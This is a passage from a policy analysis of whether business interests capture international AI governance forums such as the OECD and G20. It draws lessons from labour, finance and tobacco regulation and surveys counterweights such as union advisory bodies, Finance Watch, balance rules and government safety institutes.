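Accusing a forum of capture is much easier than following the procedure. Wallach argues that the charge lets the accuser avoid explaining why a policy is bad for the public, because anyone who defends the policy looks like a tool of industry. He also thinks the charge disguises an accusation of bad faith as neutral social science. In the 1970s, American politicians of both parties used the idea of capture to support deregulation. Wallach thinks much of that deregulation benefited the public, but he suspects Carpenter and Moss want to use the idea to justify more regulation.

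Wallach's review includes a case that seems open to reading as either capture or influence. One contributor to the Carpenter and Moss book presents the American drug regulator's attempt to control tobacco in the 1990s as a victory over industry capture. Wallach replies that opponents had respectable reasons, since the law seemingly would have required a complete ban on cigarettes. He adds that Philip Morris, the largest tobacco company, lobbied for regulation by the same agency in the 2000s, perhaps to keep out new competitors.

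Companies also make accusations of capture. Wei and colleagues question whether some claims about AI capture are sincere, citing, among other examples, statements by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Such a firm gains if legislators believe that every safety rule is designed to benefit its portfolio companies' larger rivals. Wei and colleagues also warn that declaring a policy captured while governments are still debating it can be confusing or counterproductive.

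The same standard applies when critics of business are accused of capture. Carpenter and Moss note that unions or activists could also capture a regulator, for example if they value safety more highly than the public does. Someone who thinks extreme AI risk is a distraction could claim that safety advocates captured the Bletchley summit, but would have to set a benchmark, show a shift away from it and give evidence of effective action by the advocates, just as critics of the B20 must do for business.

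### Signs that should change people's minds

The most persuasive sign of capture would be a company that warns of a danger in its own safety policy but privately asks a forum to leave that danger off its agenda. That would show intent, which is usually the hardest thing to find. Capture is less likely if companies ask for a danger to be included and governments refuse. Anthropic's public complaint that the Paris summit had missed an opportunity on extreme risk is evidence of this kind against capture.

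There is more reason to suspect capture when a secretariat copies an industry estimate of a safety rule's cost without checking it than when it publishes its own estimate, as the Basel regulators did during the Basel III negotiations. It is also a warning sign if unions, academics and civil society groups stop commenting because they can't keep up with the paperwork. Their detailed comments on the OECD's due diligence guidance suggest that this has not happened at the OECD.

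Officials' language can reveal a shared outlook with industry. In the essay collection *Making Good Financial Regulation* (Pagliari, 2012), a member of a Bank of England committee recalls that some supervisors saw the banks as "clients" before the 2008 crisis. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a review of 39 studies, proposes 33 behavioural indicators that researchers could use to look for such signs more systematically. Nobody appears to have applied them to the officials who run AI forums. A stronger sign would be that officials can explain the companies' position in detail but not the opposing one.

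Researchers should look at small decisions as well as declarations. Engstrom worries more about capture in an agency's individual enforcement choices than in its formal rules, because fewer people watch those choices. Similar decisions in AI governance include who joins an expert group, who drafts a questionnaire and which proposals reach a plenary agenda. If applicants with safety expertise regularly lose places to company staff, suspicion of capture should increase, even if every published text mentions safety. If they win places and safety still disappears as a topic, the more likely explanation is that governments didn't want it.

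## Counterweights to business influence

Proving capture takes private documents and a lot of time, so most reformers would rather change how governments take advice. A counterweight is a rule or institution meant to balance or limit business influence. Some counterweights let rival groups present their views. Others require officials to balance their advisers and publish the advice they receive, exclude companies from discussions, or give governments their own experts. Nearly all the experience with counterweights comes from labour, trade, finance and tobacco policy, and researchers know more about how they operate than about whether they change decisions.

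### Unions and campaigners at the OECD

The OECD recognises a union body, the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), as well as a business one, Business at OECD. TUAC dates from 1948, when unions organised to advise on the Marshall Plan, according to On Think Tanks' *Trade Union Advisory Committee to the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development*. On AI, the two bodies have much the same formal rights.

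The Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) has similar rights on behalf of campaigners and academics who work on digital policy, and does not admit business representatives. CSISAC says its elected steering committee of six to eight people can read the drafts that the OECD sends to its committee members, as long as they follow the OECD's disclosure rules. But people who have agreed to keep a draft confidential can't use it to rally the public.

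Business at OECD and TUAC differ more in resources than in rights. Business at OECD's *Secretariat* lists 18 people, and TUAC's *Staff* lists eight. The 18 include two interns and three employees on loan from Amazon and the Japanese insurers Sompo and Dai-ichi Life. The Amazon employee came from the company's international tax planning group and now supports Business at OECD's work on tax, including the taxation of digital business.

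The two offices are closer in AI staffing than those totals suggest. One policy manager leads Business at OECD's AI work alongside other digital subjects, and one TUAC adviser covers technology together with education, tax and gender. The bigger gap is in their memberships. Business at OECD's *Competitive Through Connections* (2026) counts more than 3,500 business delegates in OECD meetings during 2025. That figure probably counts some people several times, but TUAC's eight staff could not attend nearly as much, even with help from its affiliates.

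When the OECD convened experts to scope its 2019 AI principles, business had at least four nominees, including policy staff from IBM and Microsoft, according to the OECD's list of participants. The unions and CSISAC had two each. The principles called for a "fair transition" for workers, with talks between employers and unions as a way to achieve it, so a few people in the right meetings may have been enough to get that language included. Union representatives also sat on the expert group behind the 2026 due diligence guidance, but TUAC lost the argument over naming risks to workers. Early access did not guarantee influence for the unions or for the banks that Young studied.

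OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, monitors how companies follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. Its members pressed for new expectations on technology when governments revised the guidelines in 2023. SOMO, the Dutch research organisation that hosts the network, gets most of its money from governments and private foundations, according to its *Funders* page. Public money keeps such groups independent of companies but exposes them to budget cuts by the governments they lobby. OECD Watch planned to become an independent non-profit in 2026, partly to explore broader engagement with the OECD, according to its *Fostering civil society collaboration to drive climate, environmental, and human rights justice*.

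### Rival groups in the G20, and votes for unions at the ILO

In 2025 the G20's civil society group, the C20, drew on more than 3,000 organisations in 14 working groups, by its own count. C20 South Africa's *C20 Policy Pack 2025* (2025) makes 32 general recommendations, from debt cancellation to sport as a tool of diplomacy. One is for civil society to lead a yearly assessment that would monitor and certify AI's ethical, environmental and social effects across the G20. The assessment could eventually have covered extreme risks too, but G20 leaders did not set it up.

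The C20's declaration is dated 6 November, sixteen days before the leaders met and two months after the B20's task forces had finished. A group that has to reconcile the views of thousands of organisations on very little money will tend to be late, and by November officials have settled most of the leaders' text. The C20's position also depends on the host country. The American presidency cut most engagement groups in 2026.

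The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, has a much stronger arrangement because unions and employers vote there. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference. A governing body of 28 government, 14 employer and 14 worker members sets the conference agenda, so unions and employers don't depend on a sympathetic host government to raise a subject. The governing body put digital platform work on the 2025 agenda, a subject that affects many of the people who label data for AI companies.

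Shared power can also produce deadlock. Employers and unions at the ILO have argued since 2012 about whether one of its conventions protects the right to strike, and in 2023 the governing body referred the question to the International Court of Justice. Governments that want to agree on AI texts quickly would be reluctant to copy this model.

### Finance Watch

After the financial crisis, members of the European Parliament complained that nearly all the expert advice they received on new financial laws came from the industry. According to Kastner's *Partners in advocacy for financial reforms* (2016), 22 of them, from five of the Parliament's seven political groups, called in June 2010 for a new organisation to counter the industry's lobbying. Finance Watch held its founding assembly in Brussels a year later. Pascal Canfin, a Green member who backed it, predicted in Greens/EFA's *Financial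 regulation* that it would end the industry's "monopoly" on lobbying over financial rules.

Finance Watch's *Case for support* (2012) describes the group's method as supporting politicians with "the views of finance experts who share the same values". Its first head was a former banker. Recruits with this background could explain to legislators what a technical amendment did, which ordinary campaign groups often couldn't.

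Finance Watch could not match the financial industry's volume of lobbying. More than 700 financial organisations lobbied on the reforms, compared with about 150 civil society groups, according to SPERI's *EU mortgage reforms and the shifting power of civil society*. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that the industry had seven times as many encounters with EU institutions as NGOs, unions and consumer groups combined. *From outsiders to insiders* (Kastner, 2017) also uses this figure.

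The table compares the available figures, which cover different years and activities and so give only a rough sense of scale. LobbyFacts' *Business at OECD (BIAC)* records only BIAC's lobbying of EU institutions, while BETTER FINANCE (2026), an association of individual investors, reports its whole income. LobbyControl's *Big business spends more on lobbying than ever* (2026) adds up what the biggest companies and associations in each sector declare to the EU's lobby register.

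| Organisation | Staff | Money on record |
|---|---|---|
| Business at OECD | 18, including secondees and interns | €150,000 on EU lobbying in 2020 |
| TUAC | 8 | Not available |
| Finance Watch | Not available | €330,000 on communications, meetings and related costs, June 2011 to December 2012 |
| BETTER FINANCE | 10 | €1.28 million total income in 2025 |
| Largest finance lobbies in the EU | Not available | €66.75 million a year |
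| Largest technology lobbies in the EU | Not available | €73 million a year |

The EU helps fund groups that counterbalance the finance industry's lobbying. A 2017 regulation set aside a combined total of up to €6 million over four years for two of them, Finance Watch and BETTER FINANCE. The largest finance lobbies declare sums about fifty times BETTER FINANCE's total income.

Civil society did better than one would expect from these figures. The campaigners Kastner interviewed said they had much easier access to the Parliament after the crisis than the financial industry did. Members had come to distrust the industry, and decisions that technical committees used to take had moved to the top of the Parliament's agenda. The crisis thus created much of the opportunity, and Finance Watch was ready to use it. Even so, European financial groups won a significant move in their direction on about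 half the positions Commain counted in the Basel III debates. An AI equivalent of Finance Watch would start without a comparable crisis, in forums where technical committees still do most of the drafting.

### American law on balanced committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires most committees that advise the American government to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". Agencies must also announce meetings, normally open them to the public, and publish committee papers. The trade committees are partly exempt from the openness rules because their members see confidential negotiating positions.

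The balance rule has had little effect on trade advice. The *Washington Post* counted 566 trade advisers in 2014 and found that 480 of them, or 85%, came from companies or trade associations, and about 5% from unions. The government also runs separate committees for labour and the environment, but the industry committees can still agree on a position before anyone else sees it, and an overall count shows little about who advises on a particular clause. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the trade committees had not kept up with changes in the economy and in trade policy.

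US judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement that committees be balanced. In 1999 a federal court in Seattle ordered the government to seek an environmental representative for each of two all-industry trade committees, on wood and paper. In 2008 the appeals court that covers Seattle rejected a case by public health groups seeking places on other trade committees, because the law gave judges no standard for deciding which points of view a committee needed. In 2020 a judge in Washington, D.C., halted a presidential commission on policing, whose members all had backgrounds in law enforcement, until it complied with the Act.

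A balance rule for AI committees would face the same difficulty. A committee of ten companies, five unions and five consumer groups would look balanced, but perhaps none of them would know or care much about the risk of losing control of AI systems. An effective rule would have to specify the required viewpoints, and governments would then argue about which ones to include.

Pratt's trade committee formally had a mixed membership, but it still served the drug and computer companies' plan for patents. Mixed membership does little to limit business influence if executives run the task force that does the writing.

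### Disclosure and the OECD's advice

The OECD Secretariat wrote its own note for the June 2025 session on corporate influence, under the same title as Business at OECD's. The Secretariat defines undue influence much more broadly than Business at OECD does. Under its definition, influence can be undue even without coercion if it puts the influencer's interest above the public's or if its sheer size undermines accountability.

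The Secretariat prefers to judge conduct rather than results, because nobody can observe the policy that governments would have chosen without the lobbying. It suggests asking whether companies disclose their funding, whether officials hear independent science, and whether smaller groups have equal access. Its remedies include lobbying registers, balanced advisory groups, limits on gifts, and waiting periods before officials take industry jobs. It expects governments to need several of these at once. It also warns that heavy compliance costs could discourage useful advice and concedes that evidence on the extent of undue influence in competition policy is limited.

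Disclosure is the most common and least demanding of these remedies. Of the 32 OECD countries with data, 17 have a public lobbying register. The Secretariat notes that the information can be hard to interpret and that some companies disguise political spending as charitable donations. The OECD (2026) still rates lobbying rules among the weakest parts of its members' integrity systems.

Lobbying registers cover more organisations when officials refuse to meet unregistered lobbyists. The EU's register has grown quickly, to 17,269 organisations, largely because the Commission and Parliament now require registration for some kinds of access, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear*. Members of the European Parliament can still meet unregistered lobbyists.

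Ireland has a rule that would suit AI forums better than a general register. If a minister sets up a working group that meets certain conditions, the government must publish its members' names, their employment history and the group's terms of reference. The OECD and G20 could do the same for AI expert groups with little effort. Publishing drafts and comments would help more, because outsiders could see what changed after business commented. Delegates would resist, because governments find it harder to abandon positions they have taken in public, and sensitive bargaining might move into private conversations.

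The Secretariat also cites a 2025 experiment on trust in company-funded research. Readers trusted the research less when the company had a right to review the results, and more when it gave up that right. Contracts between AI developers and the outside evaluators who test their models probably raise the same problem.

In 2024 the OECD revised its Recommendation on lobbying to encourage companies to align their lobbying with their public commitments. An AI company that warned of a danger in its safety policy but lobbied against discussing the danger would fail this standard. Business at OECD had objected to a draft on responsible lobbying, arguing that international standards could create legal uncertainty for firms or conflict with national law. The Recommendation is addressed to national governments, so it does not govern access to the OECD's own committees.

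### Keeping the tobacco industry out

More than 180 countries have joined the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which took effect in 2005. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their public health policies on tobacco from the industry's commercial interests. The guidelines they adopted in 2008 are based on the premise of a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health.

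Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, and in public where possible. Governments should also reject partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry, give it no preferential treatment, keep people with conflicts of interest out of tobacco policy, and require companies to disclose their lobbying. The convention's members take the same approach to their own meetings. They did not grant observer status to Interpol, the international police organisation, which had accepted €15 million from Philip Morris International.

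Fooks, Smith and colleagues reviewed the article's implementation around the world in 2017 and found it partial and uneven. The Philippines adopted strict contact rules for its whole civil service in 2010. In 2015 the European Ombudsman criticised the European Commission because only its health department routinely published its meetings with tobacco lobbyists, and the Commission declined to extend the practice. A 2023 index of 90 countries, produced by campaign groups, found that more governments had worsened than improved since the previous edition. Nobody has isolated the article's effect on smoking, because countries that limit contact with the industry usually raise taxes and restrict advertising too.

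### Whether AI companies resemble tobacco companies

Birhane and colleagues think AI policy could borrow from tobacco control, for example by separating public and private interests more clearly and setting binding rules on contact between governments and companies. The comparison is fair on tactics. According to the OECD Secretariat, tobacco companies paid scientists who appeared independent and called for "more research" in order to delay rules. Yew and Judge describe a similar delay when they criticize AI companies that call safety science too young for legislation. However, AI safety science really is young, whereas the evidence that smoking causes cancer was already strong.

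Tobacco and AI are very different products. Cigarettes kill up to half of the people who keep smoking them, and no level of use is safe, so a tobacco company can help a health ministry only by selling less. AI can help doctors, teachers and engineers, and governments want their citizens to use it. Safety work also depends on the developers' cooperation. A safety institute that refused to deal with OpenAI or Anthropic would have to test their systems as an ordinary customer. It would also be hard to decide whom to exclude, since most large B20 members now use AI and some build it.

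The ban on voluntary agreements would have ruled out both the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. Frontier AI companies also helped bring catastrophic risk into official texts in 2023. Strict separation between industry and governments that year might have produced binding rules, as its supporters would hope, but it could also have produced no text on the subject at all.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which assesses whether substances cause cancer, has a more suitable rule. Scientists with a conflict of interest can attend its expert meetings and share what they know, but they do not draft the evaluation or vote on it. Developers' staff could take part in AI expert groups on the same terms. The drawback is that some of the best people in the field would lose their say over the text, and the rule could also affect the many independent academics who take money from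 AI companies.

### Governments' own experts

A government with its own specialists can check what companies say. Britain set up the first AI safety institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. The institute has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before release, but under voluntary agreements, so it can examine only what a company agrees to show. It also hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which covers biological weapons and loss of control, while the advisory bodies' papers do not. This role makes the institute the clearest case of an expert institution that keeps governments' attention on extreme risk.

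Public experts at national AI safety institutes can balance the companies, but the institutes answer to ministers, so they are a weak counterweight when the government wants a subject dropped. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

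The UN's scientific panel is less exposed to influence from any one government. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so a single company can't dominate it. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but the rules do not bar company employees from serving. The panel can only report on evidence, not prescribe policy, but it has the advantage of choosing which risks to assess.

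The EU's AI Act gives a more direct power to a panel of experts who must be independent of AI providers. The panel can send the European Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission may then use its enforcement powers, but does not have to. No intergovernmental AI forum has an equivalent.

### Which remedies come in time

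Publishing a draft comes too late if the draft already contains the important choice, as small banks found with internal ratings. Comment periods and lobbying registers also come too late, though they help researchers work out afterwards what happened. Finance Watch was too late to influence the first Basel III package, which the Basel Committee agreed six months before the group's founding assembly.

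The remedies that act earlier determine who is present when a forum chooses its subjects. They include seats on expert groups, a say in who drafts the first paper, the ILO's votes on its agenda, and a scientific panel that picks its own topics. GPAI also lets unions and civil society propose agenda items, but the Steering Group that receives these proposals can quietly ignore them.

Each forum could also, at little expense, publish the agenda items that members and outside groups proposed, with a sentence explaining each rejection. Researchers could then see which subjects a forum had dropped, evidence that is often missing from claims that industry has captured a forum. The list would not show subjects that people were too discouraged to propose, and some governments would object to having their refusals published.

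### Biases, delay and the subject nobody raised

Advisory groups that act as counterweights to business also have interests. The C20's 2025 declaration supports the Greater Eurasian Partnership, a Russian government project, and rejects sanctions that lack approval from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. A Russian delegation also recorded its objections to the passages on LGBT rights. These examples show that governments' positions can enter through a civil society channel, though they don't discredit the group's work on AI.

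Groups that focus on catastrophic risk would also need scrutiny. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Rules on declaring interests should therefore cover charities and academics as well as companies, as the OECD's revised Recommendation on lobbying does.

Delay is a more serious objection to measures that governments already support. Each additional group with a right to comment adds time, and several G20 governments want shorter texts. Delay does much less harm in setting an agenda than in drafting a rule, because a forum can discuss an extra subject without agreeing on anything.

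Rival advisers are limited mainly because they speak for their own members. TUAC's demands on AI concern bargaining, jobs and the concentration of wealth, and the G20's other groups did not name biological weapons or loss of control in their statements either. With more money, these groups would probably have secured a fuller OECD text on labour rights, but there is little reason to think they would have put extreme risk on the agenda. Getting it there would require a seat for people whose job is to study such risks, or a scientific body that reports whether or not the host is interested.

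Other businesses might also counter industry influence. Robert Jenkins, who led the trade association for British fund managers during the 2008 crisis, recalls in Pagliari's collection that bankers went to Downing Street to advise the government while officials heard from almost nobody else. He wants other firms that depend on financial stability, such as fund managers, to oppose the banks openly. For AI, the obvious candidates are insurers, some of which asked American regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurers already belong to the federations behind Business at OECD and the B20, so they could raise catastrophic risk there without any new institution.
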